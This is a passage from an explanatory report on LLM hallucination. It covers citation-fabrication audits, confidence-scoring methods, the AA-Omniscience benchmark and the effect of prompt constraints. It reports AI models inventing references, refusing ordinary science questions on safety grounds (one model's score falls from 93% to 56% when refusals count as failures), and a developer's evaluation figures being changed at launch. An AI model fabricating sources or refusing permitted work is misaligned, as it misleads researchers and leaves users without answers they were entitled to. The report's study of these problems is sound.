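In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) tested ten models without search on about a hundred topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The prompts asked for at least eight papers and told the models to cite only works they were confident existed. Naser audited 69,557 references and reported headline fabrication rates from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

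Those figures depend heavily on Naser's cutoff. Naser scores each reference out of 100, with up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and counts anything below 80 as hallucinated. A reference with a perfect title but the wrong authors and year scores 60 and fails, although it would pass Xu and colleagues' check.

Naser had GPT-4.1-mini look up 75 references that scored between 65 and 79 using web search, and it judged 71 of them to be real. The headline rates therefore include many real papers with faulty details. With the cutoff at 65, the rates fall to between 9.3% and 23.8%, which is probably closer to the rate of fabricated citations. The lower cutoff isn't perfect either, since GPT-4.1-mini judged 8 of 75 references classed as hallucinated to be real.

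Two models appear in both audits, which makes it possible to see how much the method matters:

| Model | Xu and colleagues | Naser, line at 80 | Naser, line at 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.2% | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.8% | 33.5% | 11.8% |

DeepSeek is far ahead in Xu and colleagues' audit and slightly behind in the last column. The fields, prompts and scoring all differ, so the table can't show which of these differences explains the reversal. It does show that a figure such as "14% of DeepSeek's references are fake" depends on the prompt and the matching rule as well as the model.

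Naser reports a failure rate of 74.1% for prompts about recent advances and 55.0% for prompts about the most influential papers. Both are above the overall rate of 41.7%, so the total must include another kind of prompt, probably one in which models picked papers from a supplied list of real ones. If so, the headline range understates how often references written purely from memory failed the test.

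Another condition was meant to test whether models invent references when nobody asks for any. In 3,030 responses they gave none, and Naser concludes that requests for citations cause the fabrication. But the instructions in that condition told the models not to cite papers, authors or references, so the result shows that the models followed instructions. A fairer control would have asked for an explanation without mentioning citations.

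The most useful finding in the audit may be that invented references rarely recur. Of the titles that only one model produced, 16.5% matched a real work, compared with 95.6% of those that three or more models produced. The pattern was similar when the same model received a prompt three times, with matches for 28.6% of the references that appeared in one run and 88.9% of those that appeared in at least two. This fits the previous section's account of half-remembered references, since a model tends to repeat a title it remembers but can improvise a different one each time.

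Newer models did not always do better. With the cutoff at 65, the rate fell from 16.7% for GPT-4o-mini to 9.3% for GPT-5-mini, but it rose from 19.2% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 22.8% for Haiku 4.5. All the models in both audits are now old or were never among the strongest, so neither audit gives a rate for the leading models of late 2026. Older figures still circulate, but they are only of historical interest. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated, in a set of 636.

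### What gets into papers

Fabricated citations existed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Xu and colleagues found a security paper from the summer of 2022 that cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" as a 2021 conference paper, but they checked the conference's complete proceedings and found no such paper. Between 2020 and 2024, the share of papers in their collection with at least one invalid reference stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% a year. In 2025 it rose to 1.61%. An audit that blamed AI for every invalid reference would therefore be wrong about many of them.

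Sakai and colleagues found a steeper rise in computational linguistics. They collected all 17,842 papers, including workshop papers, from the ACL, NAACL and EMNLP conferences in 2024 and 2025. Their software flagged at least one reference in 2,950 papers, and hand checks confirmed 295 of these. Of the confirmed papers, 20 came from 2024 (0.28% of that year's total) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP 2025, the latest of the conferences, the share was 3.7%.

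The count of 295 is probably too low, because the team looked mainly at references that mentioned these conferences or the preprint server arXiv. However, they also counted a reference if a similar paper existed but at least two details, such as the title and the authors, matched no reliable source. Some of those would be corrupted citations under this report's definitions.

Zhao and colleagues collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers published since 2020 in four archives: arXiv, bioRxiv for biology, SSRN for the social sciences and PubMed Central for medicine. That was too many to check by hand, so they measured how far the share of references without a match rose above its level before ChatGPT, rather than deciding which references were fabricated.

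Suppose the papers in an archive contain a million references in a given month, and 0.7% of them have no match. If the share was 0.3% before ChatGPT, the excess is 0.4 percentage points, or 4,000 references. The other 3,000 come from the usual misprints, obscure journals and parsing errors. The method doesn't identify which references belong to which group.

The actual calculation, in the *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, also allows for differences between cited venues. It fits the model

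$$U_{ijt} = \alpha + \epsilon_t + \gamma_j + \eta_{ijt}$$

where $U_{ijt}$ is 1 if reference $i$, to a work in venue $j$, has no match in month $t$, and 0 if it has one. The term $\gamma_j$ absorbs the fact that databases cover some venues worse than others, and $\eta_{ijt}$ is random error. The quantity of interest is $\epsilon_t$, the excess over November 2022, which serves as the baseline month. Multiplying it by $R_t$, the number of references that month, gives the estimated number of fabricated ones, $N_t = R_t \times \epsilon_t$.

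For August 2025 the results were:

| Archive | Excess share of references | Estimated number in the month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues fitted an exponential growth curve to the monthly numbers and used it to fill in the final months of 2025, which gave a total of 146,932 for the year. Because part of that total is a forecast, six-digit precision is not justified. Almost two-thirds of the August total also comes from PubMed Central, where they examined a random tenth of the papers. The monthly count of 8,140 implies about three million references, so they must have scaled the sample up to the full collection.

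Subtracting a baseline isolates fabricated references only if nothing else changed how many references go unmatched. If databases had become slower to index new papers, or authors had begun to cite more obscure ones, the excess would include those references too. Zhao and colleagues checked their estimates by having students look up 100 unmatched references from each archive. In the invented example above, 4,000 of the 7,000 unmatched references are fabricated, so a hand check should find that about 57% of the sample is fabricated. In all four archives, the estimate fell within the margin of error of the students' results. With samples of 100, that margin is up to about ten percentage points either way, so the test can rule out large errors in the estimate but not moderate ones.

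Two other results suggest that language models are the main cause. Subfields of arXiv with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more unmatched references, with a correlation of 0.44. The bad references are also spread across many papers, with a few in each. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1. This looks more like many authors accepting a few bad suggestions than a few authors generating whole papers, although SSRN also had a noticeable 2-point rise in the worst group.

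### Why another audit found only 4,046

In *Fabricated citations*, a letter in *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report a far smaller number. They scanned nearly 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central's open-access collection, published between January 2023 and mid-February 2026, and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 the rate was one in 458, and during the opening seven weeks of 2026 it reached one in 277.

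Zhao and colleagues included three preprint archives, but that explains only a small part of the gap between 4,046 and 146,932. Both teams used the same open-access collection from PubMed Central, and Zhao and colleagues' estimate for August 2025 alone is about twice what Topaz and colleagues found there in more than three years.

Most of the gap probably comes from which references the teams checked. Topaz and colleagues checked only the 97.1 million references, 77% of the total, that carried a PubMed ID, the number the PubMed database gives each article it lists. They compared the record under that number with what the citing paper said. But an article that doesn't exist has no PubMed ID, so an invented reference can enter this audit only if a person or some software has attached another article's number to it.

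Topaz and colleagues describe the 23% they left out as mostly websites, books and reports. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) argued that the most blatant inventions are likely to be among them too, and pointed to a materials-science article with at least nine apparently invented references, one of them by "J. Doe" and "J. Smith". PubMed does not list that article, so the audit did not cover it, but a filter on PubMed IDs would miss references like these.

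For the references that did carry an ID, software removed parsing errors, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, screened out titles that were only abbreviated or misquoted. Topaz and colleagues searched for the rest in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and counted a reference as fabricated only if none of the four had it. Three reviewers then examined 500 entries without seeing the system's classifications. Their review put the system's precision at 91%, meaning that about nine in ten of the references it flags as fabricated really are. Nobody measured its recall, the share of all fabricated references that it catches.

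Topaz and colleagues counted individual references that they can name, so a publisher could act on their list. Zhao and colleagues estimated a total without establishing which references were fabricated, but their method also picks up fabricated references that have no identifier. Their figure is probably closer to the true scale, though it may include real papers whose titles a model has garbled, which Topaz and colleagues would class as errors.

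The audits agree much better on timing, with both showing a sharp rise from mid-2024. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports Topaz and colleagues' explanation that papers take 100 to 200 days to go from submission to publication, so the effects of chatbots would appear in print after a delay. They say that more activity by paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts, and changes in which journals PubMed Central includes may also have contributed to the rise.

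Neither total measures how many papers are affected across all of science, but Naddaf and Quill made a rough estimate from their own sample. If their rate of 65 in about 4,000 publications holds generally, more than 110,000 of the roughly seven million publications from 2025 contain an invalid reference. Their rate, about 1.6%, is several times Topaz and colleagues' rate for the same year, even though Naddaf and Quill hand-checked only the 100 most suspicious publications.

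### How many get past moderators and reviewers

arXiv has no peer review, but moderators reject some submissions, and Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 of the rejected manuscripts. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in these were fabricated, several times the rate in accepted papers. Moderators were therefore turning away many of the worst manuscripts, although they don't normally check references. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of fabricated references got through, because far more papers are accepted than rejected.

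To examine peer review, Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and later appeared in journals. They estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions, which shows that reviewers and editors rarely remove such references from papers they accept. The share that survives peer review overall may differ, because the sample leaves out every manuscript that journals rejected.

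One journal editor told Naddaf and Quill that fake references led her to reject a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026. Grounded AI's chief executive said that the company's tool flags roughly ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published work. Publishers' screening before publication, which a later section describes, may therefore stop more problem references than the preprint comparison suggests.

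According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers with fabricated citations when Topaz and colleagues audited them. In one of those papers, 18 of 30 references were fabricated.

### Court filings

Invented references are also a problem in court, where lawyers and people representing themselves cite earlier cases. The lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-hallucinated material. It has grown quickly:

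- In May 2025 it held 116 cases from 12 countries, as the software developer Willison (2025) noted at the time.
- By the end of December 2025 there were about 712, some 90% of them decided that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).
- On 10 October 2026 there were 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to the legal-software vendor Vaquill (2026).

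These numbers count decisions, not references or filings. A case enters the database when a court notices the problem and writes about it. According to the database's description, quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, it does not cover the wider set of fake citations in court papers. Some of the growth must come from judges and opposing lawyers knowing what to look for. The entries also include misrepresentations of real cases, which are the legal equivalent of unsupported citations. For one British immigration case from November 2025, the database lists one fabricated precedent and four misrepresented ones.

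### Why rates in print are not rates of model error

A reader who compares 0.27% in PubMed Central with 14% or more in Xu and colleagues' tests might conclude that the tests exaggerate, or that models have improved enormously. Neither follows. Most references in a paper never came from a model, and authors and editors remove some of those that did. As a rough approximation,

$$\text{rate in print} \approx a \times m \times s$$

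where $a$ is the share of references that authors take from a model, $m$ is the share of those that are fabricated, and $s$ is the share of fabricated ones that survive all later checks.

A rate of 0.27% could mean that 2.7% of references come from models, that 20% of those are fabricated and that half of the fabricated ones reach print. It could also mean that 27% come from models and 2% of those are fabricated, with the same share reaching print. Audits of published work measure only the product of these three rates. For the same reason, a rising rate in print doesn't show that models are getting worse. If authors took four times as many references from models while the models' fabrication rate halved, the rate in print would double.

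Surveys give only a rough idea of the missing quantities. Xu and colleagues surveyed 94 researchers. Of the 75 who said they used AI tools for research, 13 admitted citing AI-suggested papers without reading them. Of 30 reviewers, 23 said they did not check references thoroughly. The survey is small and people tend to overstate their diligence, but the answers suggest $s$ is well above zero.

The rate of fabricated references in papers also depends on who is writing. Zhao and colleagues found that arXiv papers with fabricated references had senior authors who had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors, and that single authors and small teams had higher rates than large teams. An experienced group and a newcomer could use the same model and publish very different numbers of invented references, because the experienced group is more likely to notice that a paper in its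 own field doesn't exist.

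## How false confidence is scored

Researchers usually score false confidence by collecting a confidence figure for each of many answers and comparing the figures with the share of answers that are right. They use this comparison because the right level of confidence in an answer can't be looked up in a catalogue, as a reference can. Other tests omit the figure and treat answering at all as the sign of confidence.

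### Three ways to get a confidence figure

Researchers can estimate a model's confidence by using the probabilities of the tokens in its answer, by asking the model how confident it is, or by asking the same question several times and measuring how much the answers agree.

The simplest calculation multiplies the token probabilities together, so the result shrinks with every added token. A two-token answer with a probability of 0.8 for each token gets 0.64. A 20-token answer with 0.95 for each gets only 0.36, although the model was surer of every word. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over the $n$ tokens of the answer:

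$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\ln P(w_k \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{k-1})\right)$$

A lower perplexity means the model is more confident. The short answer now gets 1.25 and the long one 1.05, which puts them in the right order. But averaging can hide doubt about an important detail. In "The two countries signed the treaty in the spring of 1847", most of the words are easy to predict, so a low probability for the year has less effect on the average. Neither calculation solves the basic problem that likely wording can still be false.

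Researchers can ask any chatbot to state its confidence. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, prompts models for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score. The testing company Artificial Analysis uses the same prompt for a newer version with 1,000 questions but reports only how many answers were right, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The weakness of a stated score is that the model generates it like any other text. That would explain the preference for multiples of five that Terranova and colleagues found, and the score may have little to do with the model's internal signal of whether it is right.

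Repeated sampling avoids relying on the model's own report. The software asks the same question perhaps ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. A popular version, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are. If $p_g$ is the share of answers in group $g$, then

$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_g p_g \ln p_g$$

Suppose seven of ten answers give the year 1912, two give 1921 and one gives 1902. The entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Answers are grouped by meaning, so "in 1912" and "the year was 1912" count as the same answer. This method requires generating ten answers instead of one and using a model to group them.

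The method fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, because ten identical wrong answers also have an entropy of 0. Naser's audit of references gives a rough idea of how often that happens. About one in nine of the references that appeared in at least two of three runs matched no real work.

### Answer length does nearly as well

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared several of these methods with a much cruder one, counting the tokens in the answer. The experiments used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and three sets of short factual questions. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was right.

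The results are AUROC scores, which give the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of repeated answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
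| Variation in length of repeated answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Semantic entropy beat every length measure on both models, but it beat the best of them by only about 0.02. Perplexity was the best signal on Llama but did worse than token count on Mistral, so testing only one of the two models would have led to the wrong conclusion about perplexity.

Answer length helps detect hallucinations because wrong answers tended to be longer and to vary more in length. *The Illusion of Progress* suggests that a model adds detail to keep a wrong answer coherent and that early errors lead to further ones. The labeling may also contribute, because the judge counted refusals as hallucinations, and a refusal usually takes more words than a name or a date.

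Many earlier studies overstated how well their detectors worked because they judged answers with ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the usual ROUGE cutoff, whether or not they were true, so a detector that mostly measured length seemed very good at finding errors. On one set of questions, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 for Mistral under ROUGE but 0.584 when GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower number, but the drop from the starting value is 31%.

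The judge is also imperfect, though human annotators agreed with it far more than with ROUGE on 200 answers. The need for a simple baseline probably carries over to newer and larger models better than the exact scores do. Length is also unlikely to be very useful when a user has asked for two pages.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

Given a confidence figure for each answer, expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common summary. It sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers:

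$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. The Brier score uses no bins. It takes the squared difference between the confidence $p_j$ in each answer and the outcome $y_j$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(p_j - y_j)^2$$

Lower scores are better on both measures. Suppose models A and B each answer the same ten questions and get six right. Model A states 90% confidence in five answers, four of which are right, and 60% confidence in the other five, two of which are right. Model B states 60% confidence in all ten.

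For A, the calibration error is

$$\frac{5}{10}|0.8-0.9| + \frac{5}{10}|0.4-0.6| = 0.15$$

and the Brier score is

$$\frac{4(0.1)^2 + 1(0.9)^2 + 2(0.4)^2 + 3(0.6)^2}{10} = 0.225$$

For B, the calibration error is 0, because 60% of its answers are right. Its Brier score is

$$\frac{6(0.4)^2 + 4(0.6)^2}{10} = 0.24$$

Model A has a better Brier score than model B, even though B is perfectly calibrated. A is overconfident, but its confidence figures still help locate mistakes. A reader who checked only the five answers marked 60% would find three of the four mistakes.

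Splitting the Brier score into three parts shows this. A's score is 0.24 (the score for always stating the average accuracy), plus 0.025 for miscalibration, minus 0.04 for telling better answers from worse ones. For B, the last two parts are both zero.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model gets four of five answers right at 90% confidence and four of five right at 70%. ECE is 0.1 if the two groups are in separate bins, but 0 if they share a bin, because average confidence and accuracy are then both 80%.

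A model can't improve its expected Brier score by misreporting its confidence. If the true chance of being right is $q$ and the model states $p$, the expected score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which is lowest, and therefore best, when $p = q$. But the Brier score mixes accuracy with calibration, so a model that answers more questions correctly can beat one that is better calibrated.

### Scoring the decision to answer

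Most chatbots don't state their confidence as a percentage unless a user asks. The Artificial Analysis benchmark described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores what a model does when it may not know the answer. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. An automated system using GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and tested them on leading models to make sure they were hard enough.

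The models get no search tool and no documents. The prompt asks for only the answer and invites them to admit when they do not know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Another model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coke in millions of British thermal units per ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it can't be certain without checking a table, the response counts as not attempted.

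Version 1.1, the current one, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions from the original that had become too easy, along with 600 that it had already published, and rewrote others. Scores on version 1.1 are not directly comparable with scores on the original.

With $c$ correct, $p$ partially correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ not attempted, the two main measures are

$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

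The net score is the percentage of questions the model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. The hallucination rate is the number of questions it gets wrong divided by the number it doesn't get right.

By this definition, the hallucination rates in OpenAI's SimpleQA results would be 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini (26 wrong out of 78 not answered correctly) and 99% for o4-mini (75 out of 76).

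Subtracting one point for a wrong answer amounts to a confidence threshold of 50% under the rule described earlier. With this penalty, most models scored below zero when the benchmark came out in November 2025. GPT-5 at high effort answered 39% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 81%, for a net score of about −10. The best score was 4.8, and a program that declined every question would have come fourth out of 36 models. A year later, the top net score is 67, on a set without the easiest questions.

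### The ranking depends on the cost of a mistake

That score belongs to Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting, which is right on 79% of the questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It must therefore be wrong on about 12%. Those 12 points are more than half of the 21% it does not get right, so its hallucination rate is about 57%. (Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.)

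Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort has the lowest hallucination rate, about 4%. The comparison below assumes that it gets 49% of the questions right.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 79% | 49% (assumed) |
| Wrong | 12% | 2% |
| Partly right or not attempted | 9% | 49% |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 4% |
| Net score | 67 | 47 |

Excluding partly right answers, about 13% of the answers Fable gives are wrong, compared with about 4% for Carbon. The 57% rate therefore does not mean that more than half of Fable's answers are false.

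Whether Fable's extra answers are worth having depends on the harm a wrong one does. Let a wrong answer cost $k$ times what a right one earns. Fable then scores $79 - 12k$ and Carbon about $49 - 2k$:

| Cost of a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 47 |
| 2 | 55 | 45 |
| 3 | 43 | 43 |
| 4 | 31 | 41 |
| 9 | −29 | 31 |

Fable and Carbon score the same when a wrong answer loses about 3 times as many points as a right answer earns, which corresponds to a threshold of 75%. Per hundred questions, Fable gives 30 more right answers than Carbon and 10 more wrong ones. Three quarters of those 40 extra answers are right, so they are useful only if 75% accuracy is good enough. Someone looking for leads to follow up would want them, but a pharmacist checking a dose probably wouldn't.

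The exact crossing point depends on Carbon's assumed accuracy. The threshold would be about 78% if that accuracy were 45%, and about 72% if it were 53%. The calculation also rescores answers that the models gave without knowing the penalty. Either model might have abstained more if the prompt had stated a penalty of 4, although Moon's results suggest that it would not have abstained enough.

The full label on Fable's result is "Max, Default Fallback". *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a fallback for the earlier Claude Fable 5 that had a different Claude model retry the questions Fable refused. If the same applies here, some of the 79% comes from the other model's answers. But with the fallback off, a refusal on safety grounds would count as "not attempted" and lower the hallucination rate without showing that the model can recognize gaps in its knowledge. Such refusals can be common.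 On one set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% with the fallback and 56% when refusals counted as failures.

Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. It does not use the net score. With the figures above, Fable would score about 10.0 of these 15 points and Carbon about 9.7. A program that declined every question would score 5.

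### Objections to the test

The most serious objection to the hallucination rate is that it measures how readily a model declines to answer under one particular prompt. The prompt's instructions rank admitting ignorance above a wrong answer but don't specify by how much, so each model has to assume a penalty. A single added line made Moon's small models abstain far more often, and a differently worded prompt might change the Omniscience rates too. A model with very little knowledge can also get a low rate. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest, at 8%.

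Every model gets the same prompt, so the differences between them are real differences in behaviour. The hallucination rate alone can be misleading, so the accuracy figure appears beside it. A model that declines nearly every question will have a low hallucination rate but a net score near zero.

Even so, the rate can mislead, because it can rise as a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%. If it then learns the answers to the 30 it declined, it gets 80 right and the same 20 wrong, but its rate rises to 100%. Something similar may account for part of Fable's 57%, since the few questions it still misses probably include many where it has a false memory and no sense of doubt. The percentage wrong out of all questions does not have this flaw, and in the example it stays at 20%.

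Another objection is that people now use chatbots with web search, which the test forbids. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives results for three older models on separate tests of recall and search:

| Model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% |

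The gap between the best and the worst shrank from 46 points to 11. The tests use different questions, so the gain from search is only approximate, but large differences in recall evidently don't necessarily carry over to systems that can search.

Artificial Analysis replies in its launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), that a model needs some knowledge to search well. Its example is a question about MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that takes the letters to mean "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong thing. This is a fair defence of testing recall, but it doesn't show that the hallucination rate predicts errors when search is switched on.

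The test also gives no credit for hedged answers. The instructions to the grader include a question about who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. The right answer is Carl Ginet. A response that does not claim to know but suggests Alvin Goldman or Ginet is graded as not attempted and gets no credit, although it would help a reader a lot. A Brier score would allow credit for a likely answer given with a warning, but the model would have to state its confidence as a percentage, which brings back the problems of stated confidence. Short answers with four possible grades are at least easy to mark consistently.

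Scoring longer work is harder. Graders for AA-Briefcase, a set of office tasks with the same 15% weight in the Intelligence Index, see the finished document but not the sources it cites. Artificial Analysis says they are instructed to judge whether citations are "present, specific, and well-formed", so a fabricated citation in the right format could pass. The company's version of a legal benchmark by the firm Harvey is stricter, because it compares each document with the source files and gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination.

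### Error rates on ordinary traffic

Developers publish much lower error rates for the questions people ordinarily ask. OpenAI has measured these rates on ChatGPT conversations and on prompts designed to resemble those conversations. The rows for real traffic below come from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, and the others come from an Aigazine report on GPT-5.2's documentation.

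| Model | Test | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Real traffic | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| o3 | Real traffic | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Real traffic | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Similar prompts | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Similar prompts | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The 0.8% figure is a share of individual claims, and a response usually contains several. About one in 17 responses from the same model had a major error. If errors were independent and all major, about seven claims per response would produce the difference between the two rates.

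GPT-5 Thinking appears in both tests. In the later test, its share of wrong claims is a quarter of that in the earlier test, but its share of responses with a major error is higher. The prompts, the graders or the definition of a major error must have changed, so readers can compare models within a test but not across the two.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a different population, conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. It measures how often Astra makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI warns that it expects these rates to be much higher than in ordinary use. The choice of conversations may also favour Astra over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If some of the flagged errors came from Sol, the test set includes questions that Sol is already known to get wrong.

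OpenAI's announcement of Astra in September 2026 gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for Sol, probably from the same test. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the figures changed to 2% and 9.4% on launch day and later changed back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model and the test run.

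The rate is so low that two points is half of it. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to Forlini that the system card doesn't give the number of test items, which readers need to work out the margin of error. That margin would be about 1.2 points either way with 1,000 items and 2.8 with 200.

An error rate near 1% and a hallucination rate above 50% can both be true, even of the same model, because

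$$\text{share wrong} = (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times \text{hallucination rate}$$

Fable fails to get 21% of the questions on AA-Omniscience right. Its hallucination rate is 57%, so it gives wrong answers to 57% of that 21%, or 12% of all the questions. A model with the same hallucination rate would be wrong on only 0.8% of everyday claims if it failed to get 1.4% of them right. The failure rate could be this much lower in everyday use because models know many of the things people ask about well, and search can supply some of what they don't know, whereas Artificial Analysis chose its questions because models found them hard.

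The average over ordinary traffic is therefore a poor guide for a user with an unusual question. A request for papers on an obscure topic, answered without search, is much closer to the Omniscience questions than to a typical ChatGPT conversation.

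## Demands and false premises in the prompt

The wording of a request changes how often a model invents something, even when the topic stays the same. Suppose a user asks why Orvanger and Tsele, the invented authors from the first section, retracted their article on night shifts. When people write "Why did X retract Y?", the retraction has nearly always happened, and the text that follows gives a reason. Replies such as "there is no such article" are rare. A model that has learned these patterns therefore assigns a high probability to a reason, such as faulty data, and a low probability to a denial.

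Demands about format can have a similar effect, and may have done so when Niimi asked for five papers and no explanation. In a numbered list of references, the token after "1." will almost certainly begin a surname, and after four of the five entries the most likely continuation is a fifth. Later training can still teach a model to object instead. The experiments below measure models' replies, not these probabilities, so they are consistent with this account but don't prove it.

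### Strict requests for references

Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot write 36 academic-style documents and looked up the references in three databases. Prompts with stricter citation requirements led to higher rates of invalid or inconsistent references. Prompts without such requirements more often led to unsupported claims about concepts.

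The thirty-six documents include nine from each system, spread over several kinds of prompt, so one odd document could noticeably change a result. The direction of the results is still plausible, because a demand for references probably moves some errors from the prose into the reference list, where a database search can catch them.

A much larger experiment shows which demands make citations less reliable. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (Zhao, Tang and Qian, 2026) tested four models on 144 research questions without web search and checked 17,443 references. The basic prompt asked for a paragraph with exactly five references. Other versions restricted the years of publication, asked for a survey of the field with eight references, told the model not to claim access to memorised training documents, or combined all three. The table gives the share of references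 that software could match to a real work.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, five references | 38.1% | 23.5% | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Restricted years | 11.9% | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Survey, eight references | 47.5% | 20.3% | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| No claims about memorised documents | 34.9% | 17.5% | 7.8% | 4.5% |
| All three | 10.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

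The unmatched references include some real ones. Between 36% and 61% were classed as partial matches. In a hand check of 35 of these, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real and 15 remained unclear.

Restricting the years did the most harm, although at most 2.6% of the models' references fell outside the permitted years. The models also supplied five references nearly every time. A program that checked only the format and the dates would have passed almost all of this output.

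Some of the drop could come from real papers with altered years, which would be corrupted citations rather than fabricated ones. If a model changed an older paper's date by two years or more to fit the permitted range, the reference would lose all the points for the year, and any other small error would then put it below the cutoff for a match. But the share of Claude Sonnet's references that the software classed as fabricated rose from 15.7% to 34.7%, which accounts for most of the 26-point drop, so altered years are probably a minor factor.

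More surprisingly, the survey prompt, which asked for more references, raised Claude Sonnet's matched references per response from about 1.9 to 3.8. This is probably because a survey has room for a field's famous works, which models remember best, whereas a limit to recent years excludes most of them. If a model can recall $r$ suitable works and gives the $k$ references a prompt demands, where $k > r$, at least $k - r$ of them must be wrong. A prompt can therefore cause errors by demanding more references, which raises $k$, or by restricting which works are suitable, which lowers $r$.

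This doesn't explain why Qwen 2.5 14B fell from about 0.45 matched references per response to 0.15. Nothing in the survey prompt stopped it from listing the works it had cited before. Perhaps the more complicated instructions hurt a small model's performance, but the experiment can't show that.

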